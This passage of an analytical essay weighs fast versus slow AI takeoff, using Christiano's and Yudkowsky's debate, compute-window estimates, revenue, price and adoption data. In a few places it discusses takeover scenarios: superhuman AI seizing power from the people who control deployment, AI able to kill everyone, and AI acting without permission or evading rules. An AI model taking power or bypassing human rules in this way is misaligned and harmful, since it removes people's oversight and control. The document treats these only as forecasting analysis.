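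Research has sped up much less than AI's share of the code suggests. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). By Amdahl's law, research would be five times as fast if AI did 80% of the work, and a gain below twofold means AI does less than half. The 26% on Anthropic's index would make research about 1.35 times as fast, which fits the company's description much better.

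Writing code is only one part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, and that Anthropic describes this as a case of Amdahl's law.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. But OpenAI estimated that in October its agents still failed most tasks of even four to eight hours.

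*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues, combines such figures to test whether AI progress is already self-sustaining. It assumes a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It also estimates that 1% more effective compute raises a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by 0.065 points. For progress to be self-sustaining, those 0.065 points must add at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

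Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, a compounded gain of 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Anthropic has stated that research is less than twice as fast, which would give under 4.5% a point. Research productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach 15% a point.

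But if the return to research were 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold would fall to about 8% a point, slightly below the 9% from the engineers' reports. The benefit of each point is also probably growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the calculation is decent evidence that progress did not sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but weak evidence about the next two years.

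Another figure from OpenAI could instead raise the threshold. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before and algorithmic progress has not sped up to match, the return is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and experienced forecasters gave 8%. At three times the central speed, crossing a 4-OOM window would take 13 months. Both groups answered before AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, so they might give higher probabilities now.

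### The AI Futures Project's takeoff period

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that takeoff, as it defines the term, would last about 1.5 years at full speed. This period starts with the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Davidson's three years and the AI Futures Project's 1.5 years cover different periods, so the shorter figure is not simply a more aggressive estimate. His period starts at the 20% mark, which might come before or after AI fully automates coding. It ends when AI matches human professionals, a lower standard than beating the best experts, so part of the 1.5 years may come after his endpoint.

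The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. If AI helps little until it can do nearly all of the coding, the lower part of the window takes about as long as it would without AI, and the acceleration comes near the top.

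In Gan's scenario, which is fitted to the 1.5-year estimate, the change comes late. By the end of the period, AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. By Gan's equations, AI covers the first half of the distance in about 15 months and the second half in three months, although compute grows at a constant rate.

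## Whether slightly weaker systems are useful enough to spread out the change

Christiano's reply works only if the systems that come before human-level AI are valuable across the economy, not only in AI research. It assumes that a slightly worse AI is easier to build and so comes first, and that its effect would be almost as large as that of human-level AI.

Christiano supports this with an economic argument. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that would merely transform the world, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits. A rival could also have bought a large military advantage earlier, for less money, and used it against the leader. Christiano thinks the rule has a good historical record, with nuclear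 weapons as the biggest exception.

### Why a near miss might be worth little

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, though perhaps only by hours. He denies that its effect will be nearly as large as the better AI's, and he gave several reasons when he and Christiano debated the essay in 2021.

An earlier system may contain 19 of the 20 key ideas in a later one without having 95% of its ability. Most of AlphaGo's components were standard, yet it broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in business, and challenges others to name a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, or a cryptocurrency that preceded Bitcoin by a year and carried a tenth of its transactions.

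Amazon and Bitcoin are odd examples because shoppers and traders gather where others already are. A small lead can win most of such a market, so a rival's tiny share is weak evidence of how good its product was. Online shopping as a whole grew over many years.

Physical thresholds are better examples. In a nuclear pile, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of further splits that each split causes is called k. Yudkowsky compares a pile where k is 0.999 with one where it is 1.001. After 10,000 rounds of splitting, a burst of neutrons has shrunk about 22,000-fold in the first pile and grown about 22,000-fold in the second. Physicists at the University of Chicago had an almost critical pile only about an hour before they had the first critical one (k = 1). Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself will behave like this, and so will be mediocre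 at improving itself only very briefly.

Christiano replies that an earlier, weaker system would have started runaway self-improvement first. If an AI can improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there was one that could do it in a month. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when the two are making progress at about the same speed. Once AI has doubled the field's productivity, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the doublings after the first would fit into a single year. His scenario therefore also ends abruptly, but people would see it coming.

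The comparison with the pile supports his view more than it first seems to. A pile fed with neutrons from outside multiplies them by 1/(1 − k) even below the threshold, which is tenfold at k = 0.9 and a thousandfold at k = 0.999. Human researchers are a similar outside source for AI research, and the gain from partly automating that research follows a formula of the same form. Output therefore rises steeply before the process can sustain itself. How much warning that gives depends on how fast k rises, which the comparison doesn't settle.

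Yudkowsky also doubts that anyone will recognise the precursor's worth in time. The slightly worse AI's results may not persuade a board to spend $100 million on a larger version. He points out that important inventions often come from the edge of a big field. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were investing billions in better software, but no other team of similar size and hardware was building a similar system. In the same way, someone might spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it.

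Christiano agrees that progress can jump in neglected areas, but he expected AI to stop being neglected as trillions of dollars went into research and hardware. Investment has since moved a long way toward that level, though it may not be going to the approach that leads to AGI. Yudkowsky allowed in 2021 that the first path to AGI might be among the heavily funded ones, and thought everyone would die in that case too.

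### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees matters most to Yudkowsky's case because it concerns intelligence itself. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but they have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. Evolution did not first produce a species with 95% of our generality and 10% of our impact.

Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for what made humans powerful. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes and assesses this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Technology, science and shared knowledge matter little to a chimpanzee's success. Natural selection doesn't favor traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by sharing what they know even if their group gains a lot. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could therefore go unused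 for a very long time.

In Christiano's account, a trait improves gradually while selection acts on it, but it can change very fast as a side effect of something else. AI developers aim for usefulness all along, so he expects the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee to be far more useful than a chimpanzee. If generality is very valuable, developers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early.

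He also puts a limit on how much the human leap can prove. Suppose intelligence improves smoothly when someone aims for it, and that evolution, aiming at something else, would still have produced a leap like ours with probability p. The leap is then at most 1/p times as probable if intelligence is naturally lumpy as it is if intelligence improves smoothly. If p is 50%, the leap can at most double the odds of lumpiness, so someone who started at 20% should end at 33% or less. If p is 10%, the same person could end as high as 71%. How much the leap proves therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's story was beforehand. Yudkowsky thinks that theories built to explain away an awkward observation often deserve a low prior.

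His main reply is that we can't infer the shape of the new curve from a difference between evolution and engineering. Christiano's argument requires AI that is general enough to double the world economy in four years but doesn't lead to anything much more general during those years. Aiming for usefulness doesn't guarantee that such a stage exists. Humans are proof that a compact design with very broad ability is possible, and developers might find one before weaker systems have had time to spread.

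Yudkowsky grants that AI may become general at a less sophisticated stage than our ancestors did. But unlike an early hominid, it might already write good code, do exact arithmetic, think much faster than a brain and have access to its own program. Its owners could also give it 100 times as much compute as soon as the first results excited them. Christiano's point implies that the first general AI will be weaker, but doesn't show that several years will pass before a dangerous one.

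Ngo divides the disagreement into two questions. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, meaning knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to. He gives only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Ngo doesn't multiply these estimates, but if Christiano's answer required both and they were independent, it would have a 15% chance of holding. He calls the estimates very rough, and writing the post moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

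Part of his doubt comes from how copying errors cause skills to be lost. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability q, the skill lasts about 1/(1 − q) steps before someone gets it wrong, which is 10 steps at 90% and 20 at 95%. A small improvement in memory or attention could then greatly increase how much culture a species accumulates, even if evolution had selected for culture all along. Ngo puts 40% on culture being of little use to animals without human-level skills in other areas, 45% on evolution not having selected for it directly, and 15% on its being too complex for them to acquire. Only the second explanation clearly supports Christiano.

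Ngo's other doubt is about developers, who may overlook simple ideas, as researchers did when they neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. An idea found late may also produce a bigger jump, because there is more compute to use it with. Developers also choose a network's training goal rather than design its internals, so the ability they get may not be quite the one they wanted, which Ngo calls capabilities misspecification. If they train on whatever is easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, broad usefulness could again arrive as a side effect. The recent reliance on problems with checkable answers is a mild case of this.

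I think this weakens Christiano's answer less than the 30% figure suggests. Even developers who are poor at finding good ideas can produce a gradual rise in usefulness if they keep testing how useful each model is and building on the useful ones. A missed idea can still cause a jump when someone finds it, but developers probably won't ignore usefulness itself for millions of years, as evolution did.

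The human leap may also have had a cause that AI development lacks. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.3 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic selection acts only once. Once people could pass on even a tiny part of what they learned, knowledge grew far faster than genes changed. AI developers have no similarly large source of wasted learning to draw on, since most of the compute in a training run already goes into learning. AI that does AI research would create a new feedback loop, but in a process that is already fast.

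### Uneven skills and the price of checking

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano applies to any kind of AI. General pretraining could make AI about equally good at everything, which would change how useful a slightly weaker system is.

AI Impacts considers the opposite case, in which a system's skills are uneven. To replace a person at a task, a system must reach a minimum level in every skill the task requires, and by then it may be far better than people at some of them. Self-driving cars that are safe enough for all roads might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when those cars become common. AI Impacts doubts that this causes large jumps in general, because new processes often replace old ones, yet large jumps are rare.

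People can also use a partial system alongside their own skills, as drivers do with computer navigation. Ngo gives this as a reason to expect AI's usefulness to grow gradually even if researchers miss big ideas. A worker can cover for an AI's gaps, whereas an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. Some skills can't be combined this way, though. For example, a human driver can't use the quick reactions of a computer that drives badly.

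A system that is slightly below professional level at everything has no strong skills that a last improvement could suddenly make useful, which removes one source of jumps. But it also can't fill many gaps for the professionals it works with, since they are better at each part of the job, so it can only offer them cheap attempts.

What cheap attempts are worth depends mostly on the cost of checking them. Let a professional's fee for a job be 1, and suppose the professional never fails. An AI attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the professional does the job after all. The expected cost is c + v + (1 − p), so the customer saves

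p − c − v

of the fee. For work that nobody can check in time, where a failure costs L, the saving is 1 − c − (1 − p)L. The table sets c at 0.02.

| AI's success rate | Saving if checking costs 0.1 | Saving if checking costs 0.6 | Saving with no check, if a failure costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | None | None |
| 80% | 68% | 18% | None |
| 95% | 83% | 33% | None |
| 99% | 87% | 37% | 48% |
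| 99.9% | 88% | 38% | 93% |

Code with good automatic tests is close to the first of these cases. Legal research may be closer to the middle one, because a lawyer who checks every citation and argument redoes much of the work. Controlling an aircraft belongs in the last column, where AI has no value until it succeeds about 98% of the time.

These differences spread out AI's effects even if it is equally capable in every field. In the earlier example of tasks with many steps, the error rate halved with every half OOM of effective compute. If the same held here, going from 50% to 98% would take 2.3 OOMs, or nearly two years at the central speed. AI would save money on well-tested code nearly two years before it was any use for the unchecked work. This counts against the premise that AI below the window changes little, at least for work that is easy to check.

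AI might also learn to do the checking. If one model became good at judging other models' work in every field, v would fall everywhere at about the same time, and many jobs would cross their thresholds together. The spread in checking costs helps prevent an abrupt change only while people do most of the checking, or while AI checkers are much better in some fields than in others.

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 4 hours 49 minutes. For an 80% success rate, the tasks had to be almost eleven times shorter, at 27 minutes. If both lengths double every four months, the length at 80% success will take about 14 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes.

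Customers who need more than 80% reliability can only rely on the model for much shorter tasks. Extending the curve through METR's two figures gives task lengths of about 7 minutes at 90% reliability and 7 seconds at 99%. METR's tasks can't test anything as short as 7 seconds, so that figure only indicates how steeply task length falls. The same model can be valuable to a programmer with good tests and close to useless for someone who can't tolerate one failure in a hundred.

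AI Impacts gives a general reason to expect value for money to change more smoothly than performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful when their bullets exceeded 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such gun would be far better but also far more expensive, so value for money would barely jump. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. Companies that badly need reliable AI can similarly pay for repeated attempts and human review before the model alone is good enough. The argument is theoretical, as AI Impacts acknowledges, and it fails when nobody knows about the threshold in advance.

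### What the two sides expected by now

In 2021, Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up programming a great deal before the end. He suggested that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year.

Yudkowsky predicted less, and would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two. He did say that lightly regulated products such as Codex were where he would bet on a big jump in income. He and Christiano considered a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it was jumpier, but they never agreed on how to measure it.

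Christiano was right that weak assistants would come first and that people would pay for them, but he far underestimated how much. Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 gives $320 million in 2026, and one hundredth of Anthropic's reported revenue is already twice that.

Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. In May 2026, the French technology site Clubic reported a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. That is about threefold in three months, which fits the rise in Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year.

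The later figures are less certain. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on one unnamed source for Anthropic's run rate at the end of July. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI had passed $40 billion. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources at the end of September, and OpenAI did not respond to questions from Reuters. An increase from about $40 billion to about $70 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary, and the two reports may not have measured the same thing.

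Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first quarter, then a little more than doubled over the next four months, a rate of about tenfold a year. Growth that speeds up so sharply and then slows is closer to Yudkowsky's "jumpier" than to a smooth exponential. But revenue at each stage was far higher than at the one before, and customers paid for models that were clearly worse than the next ones, as Christiano's claim about predecessors requires.

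Suppose that people who expect a fast takeoff think AI's yearly revenue will reach a maximum of between $10 million and $10 trillion before the takeoff, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Christiano's view requires revenue to pass through the whole range. The two companies' reported revenue adds up to about $135 billion, which rules out 69% of the fast-takeoff possibilities and so shifts the odds towards his view by a factor of about 3.2.

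The answer depends heavily on the starting range. It was long clear that ordinary software could earn billions, for example from translation, so a fairer range might begin at $10 billion. The odds then improve only 1.6 times. Someone who expected a ceiling above $1 trillion shouldn't update at all. Yudkowsky imagined in 2021 that AI companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry before the end, so revenue of this size doesn't contradict what he said. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* notes that the figures also fit an investment bubble, or narrow applications that are useful but won't lead to AGI soon.

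### Revenue and the four-year doubling

The four-year doubling in Christiano's test requires growth of about 19% a year. World output is roughly $110 trillion, so growth at that rate would add about $21 trillion in a year, compared with about $3 trillion in a normal year. The two companies' combined revenue of $135 billion is about 0.12% of world output.

Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI adds. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that competition can keep a company's earnings well below the value of its product, so AI may add more than its revenue. It may also add less, because some customers have switched from other software and some are start-ups spending investors' money.

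*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model that links growth in AI output to Christiano's test. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is the sum of human and AI output. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within one year when AI output grows from equal to human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output adds the rest, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output grows much faster than threefold a year, the takeoff counts as fast.

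The table shows how much AI adds to total output each year, with human output held constant.

| Yearly growth of AI output | Four years before | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Year of doubling | Total rise over the four years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2% | 7% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 98% |
| Fivefold | 0.2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 100% | 33% |

Even in the slow case, AI adds less to world output in the first year than ordinary growth does. Four years before the doubling, AI would have little visible effect on world output, although AI companies' revenue would already be over $1 trillion if it matched AI output.

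Under this model, the revenue evidence counts partly against Christiano. Rapid growth shows that weaker systems are valuable, as he claims. But OpenAI's revenue more than tripled in 2025, and both companies seem to have grown faster in 2026. If AI's total output grew that fast until it was a large part of the economy, the takeoff would be fast by his own test. If AI output started at $135 billion and grew fivefold each year, it would reach a third of today's world output in about three and a half years. If it grew threefold each year, it would equal all of today's world output in about six years. Few businesses keep up either rate for long, and limits on chips and money may bring growth below threefold well before then.

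An earlier sign to watch for, from the same 2021 conversation, is a year in which world output grows 10%. Christiano thought such a year was very likely before the end, and Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused one, it would look much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. World output hasn't come close to growing that fast. In the model, with human output growing 3% a year, a 10% year would come about three years before the doubling year if AI output tripled annually, and less than two years before it if AI output grew fivefold annually.

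Some of what has happened fits Yudkowsky's view better. Christiano expected companies to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research before a takeoff, and AI revenue to probably be in the trillions by then. AI already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development by the company's own index, while the revenue of the two companies is far below $1 trillion. AI may therefore take over most research before it earns what Christiano expected. Yudkowsky expected prototypes to be much more advanced than anything on sale, but so far that gap has been short. OpenAI withheld one model and released a successor within weeks.

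Christiano's claim that AI will double the pace of the whole field well before a runaway takeoff is still untested. Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that its own research was probably not yet twice as fast. Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky that if human gatekeepers always hold research back, the doubling will never happen and he will have been wrong. He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if, for reasons unrelated to AI's ability, people refuse or are unable to use it for AI research and then one day start.

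## Running costs and delays in adoption

An AI system can be good enough to do a job for years before it changes how anyone works. Running it may cost more than employing the people it would replace, and organisations need time to adopt it. Both problems matter for Christiano's reply, because weaker systems can make the change less abrupt only if people use them before stronger ones arrive.

### Trading training compute for running compute

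A trained model often does better when it spends more computation on each problem, for example by writing many answers and submitting the best. In Davidson's example, a training run is ten times too small for human-level AI, and the model compensates by using 100 times as much computation when it runs. Human-level work could therefore appear before anyone completes a training run large enough for human-level AI, but it would be expensive.

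At the central speed of 1.2 OOMs a year, the smaller run comes ten months before the full-sized one. If the full-sized model can do a job for 3% of a professional's fee, the smaller model, using 100 times the computation, would cost three times the fee. Only customers who can't find a professional, or can't wait for one, would pay that much, and everyone else would switch over the next ten months as the price fell. But if the full-sized model cost 0.1% of the fee, the smaller one would cost 10%, and everyone could switch ten months early. So the trade spreads out adoption only where the smaller model's running costs are high relative to the fee.

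Davidson expects compute for running AIs to be plentiful. His best guesses are that training human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP and running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP a second, both with 2020 algorithms. Computers that finish such a training run in about four months (10^7 seconds) perform 10^29 FLOP a second, enough to run 10 trillion copies, which is also the number he gives. Before developers can train human-level AI, they could use extra running compute to make up for some of the missing training. In his example, a model trained with 10^34 FLOP, 100 times less than human-level AI needs, runs on enough chips for 100 billion human-level AIs and might do the work of 1 billion of them. He thinks trades like this could cut the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and adding them to his simulation brings full automation about five years closer.

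The number of copies available depends on how much compute training takes. If human-level AI took only 10^28 FLOP to train and each copy still needed 10^16 FLOP a second, the same calculation would give 100,000 copies, far too few to replace the world's office workers. Davidson adds that below 10^28 FLOP there may not be enough copies to speed up AI research much.

Extra thinking could also narrow the compute window. If developers have more spare running compute near the top of the window than at the bottom, extra thinking might lower the top by 2 OOMs and the bottom by only 1. A 4-OOM window would then shrink to 3 OOMs and take 2.5 years to cross instead of 3.3. If both ends fell equally, takeoff would start sooner and last just as long.

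### Copying a finished model

Copying software costs almost nothing, so the chips that trained a model can start running copies of it as soon as training ends. This seems to be a reason to expect an abrupt change, since the world could go from having no human-level AI to having millions of copies of one in a week.

AI Impacts replies that nearly all software can be copied this way. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. If 50 million copies of a model are already in use and its successor does 20% more valuable work per chip, switching every chip overnight raises the value of their output by 20%. In AI Impacts' view, copying can magnify a jump that has some other cause, but it's hard to see how copying alone could cause one.

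The reply holds only if slightly worse copies are already in use. If a company keeps several generations of models to itself, its customers' old copies may be much worse than the model it finally releases. If the company also moves chips from research to running the new model, the copies on those chips replace no earlier ones. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so this could add many copies.

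The supply of chips also limits how many copies of an AI can run. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for compute capacity measured in the usual way. At the faster rate, going from enough copies for a fifth of a workforce to enough for all of it takes about 13 months. Davidson's milestones depend on this supply, because he counts a task as automatable only when enough copies can run. The limit may not last long, though. Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the AI compute build-out could support more agents than the United States has workers.

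### How fast prices fall

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* imagines the first AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a price of $50,000. If a programmer would do the job for $5,000, few people will use the AI until it becomes ten times cheaper. More generally, if an ability first costs P, people will buy it at H, and its price falls by a factor of g each year, they wait

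log(P/H) / log(g)

years. The wait depends heavily on g, and published estimates of it differ enormously.

AI companies usually charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices from February 2024 to August 2026 and a scale of ability built from benchmark scores to measure how prices changed between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Price of Progress* tracks the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13x a year, a figure that Zhu says refers to the cost of completing a task.

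| What the measure follows | Fall in price, per year | Wait for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own list price per token (Zhu) | 1.07x | 33 years |
| List price per token at equal ability (Zhu) | 1.7x | 4.5 years |
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (*The Price of Progress*) | 5x to 10x | 12 to 17 months |
| Cost of completing a task (Epoch AI) | 13x | 11 months |

The first row hardly changes because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price instead, and an index that follows each model separately misses the improvement. When Zhu adjusts for ability, prices fall about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The whole decline comes from new models, since the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and the adjusted index did not fall between January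 and July 2026.

Zhu estimates prices for the whole market, while the faster estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given level. Someone who wants one particular ability and can change supplier will see prices closer to the faster estimates. A company that stays with its usual supplier may see prices closer to Zhu's.

Prices per token and per task can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. Token use fell 8.6-fold, but each token cost almost three times as much, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* points out that reasoning models can have the opposite effect, making a task more expensive even when their tokens are cheaper, because they use so many.

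Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish that it fell. But the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says the analysis therefore can't be used to test the 13x figure.

The measured rate of price decline also depends on which model is the starting point. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million tokens in June 2020, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. The price fell 600-fold, or about 4-fold a year. Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, and measured from GPT-4's price of $30 in March 2023, the fall was 300-fold in under two years, or about 20-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* similarly finds that prices fell 31-fold a year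 for the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

New abilities tend to start expensive and get cheap quickly. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose between 3x and 18x a year, and that about half the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending on running the models. It cites OpenAI's o3, whose most expensive setting cost about $3,000 per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles. If AI that can do human-level work follows this pattern, banks and drug companies may have it a year or two before small firms can afford it.

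Redwood Research estimates that the best models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models have improved. The cost of running them has gone up because they now do longer tasks. Since half the attempts fail, a successful one costs about 6% of what a person would, plus the cost of finding the failures. AI is therefore cheap enough for tasks like these as soon as it can do them, so running costs mainly delay work that needs far more reasoning or far more reliability.

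### When the stronger system takes effect first

Delays in adoption could shorten the change instead of spreading it out. Suppose a weak system becomes available in year 0 and a strong one W years later. It takes L1 years before the weak system has large effects, and L2 years for the strong one. The weak system's effects arrive in year L1 and the strong system's in year W + L2, so the time between them is

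W + L2 − L1

If both systems take equally long to spread, their effects are W years apart, just like their abilities. But a stronger system may spread faster, because it needs less help from people and can fit more easily into a company's existing work. If W is 3 years, and the weak system takes 5 years to spread (L1) while the strong one takes 1 (L2), the gap between their effects is −1 year. The strong system has its effects in year 4, before the weak one would have had its effects in year 5.

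Christiano answers that today's AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and the AI in between will take an intermediate time. That is plausible, but in the example the effects still arrive in reverse order, even though capability and deployment time both change smoothly. A system halfway between the weak and strong systems would arrive after 1.5 years and take 3 years to spread, so its effects would come in year 4.5, after the strong system's and before the weak one's.

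How abruptly effects arrive depends on how fast the delay shrinks. If a system arrives at time t and its effects follow after a delay L(t), they come at t + L(t), which moves forward by 1 + L′(t) years for each year of progress in ability. If the delay shrinks by half a year each year, effects arrive twice as fast as abilities. If it shrinks by a full year each year, the effects of every system arrive together, and if it shrinks faster than that, later systems have their effects before earlier ones.

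This makes a wide compute window less reassuring. If the weak system takes 5 years to adopt and the strong one takes 1, their abilities have to arrive more than 4 years apart for the weak system to matter first. If compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, the window has to be wider than 4.8 OOMs, slightly more than Davidson's best guess.

The formula also treats the two systems as separate projects, which real companies may not do. A company that starts reorganising in year 0 and finishes in year 5 will then install the best model available, not the model of year 0, and will get the effects of both systems at once.

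### Which delays will shrink

Davidson's simulation leaves out delays in deployment. He expects them to be short in AI research and chip production, where companies face fewer regulations and don't need to win over customers. In most other fields, he expects caution to slow AI's effects more than its abilities, although competition may limit the delay in strategically important areas.

Davidson makes one large exception, which is that superhuman AI might remove the delays by speeding up deployment or by taking power from the people responsible for them. Most of AI's effect on the world could then come quite suddenly, after AI had passed human ability. He thinks the time from AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output to AI that could kill everyone will be many years shorter than his simulation predicts, and "plausibly negative". The second milestone is about what AI could do,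 so adoption delays don't postpone it. With the numbers above, the gap would be W − L1, or −2 years.

The one-year limit in his definition of "readily" already allows for some of this, since systems that would take five years to install do not count towards the 20% mark, and this narrows the window he estimates. Companies may still take much longer than they need to, though better AI could reduce this unnecessary delay.

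Yudkowsky expects most of the delay to come from rules. He argues that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour would change little. He also argues that cheap, flawless translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. Governments could already open borders and allow more houses, he says, if doubling the economy mattered that much to them. It will be just as illegal for AIs to build houses where people may not. He therefore expects little growth until an AI can get around the rules altogether.

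This is persuasive for the weak system, but the same rules apply to a strong system that obeys them. A medical regulator may take as long to approve a drug from the strong system as one from the weak system. In heavily regulated industries L1 and L2 could both be long, so the effects would come late but in the usual order. The order reverses more easily where the delay comes from the work of installing AI, which a stronger system can do itself, or where AI acts without permission.

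### How fast companies are adopting AI

The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both 2026). If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in almost five years. If it followed an S-curve, as adoption of new technologies often does, it would do so in a little under three and a half years. At the central speed, AI crosses a 4-OOM window in about the same time.

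The Census figures also matter for AI Impacts' point about copies. More than three-quarters of US firms reported no AI use, so a human-level system would have no slightly worse copies to replace at those firms. Some of their employees probably use chatbots on their own, but that prepares a company much less than rebuilding its work around AI does.

Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. We would expect this if the gains come years after companies install AI, but also if many of these projects never pay off.

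Programming is a good place to measure AI's effects because AI is already good at it and people can count the results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If coding were 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30%. The remaining work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, would explain the gap between coding activity and releases without any delay in adoption.

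Remaining work of this kind keeps the gains small until AI can also do the other 64% of the work, whereas a delay ends after some time even if AI stops improving. Once AI can do that work, the gains could grow quickly, so people who see only the 30% might underestimate what the next few models will do.

The low numbers may also partly reflect the models' limited ability. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. If strong benchmark scores overstate how useful a model is, companies don't have human-level AI yet, so the low numbers aren't a delay in adopting it. L1 would then be shorter than it looks, which makes a reversal less likely.

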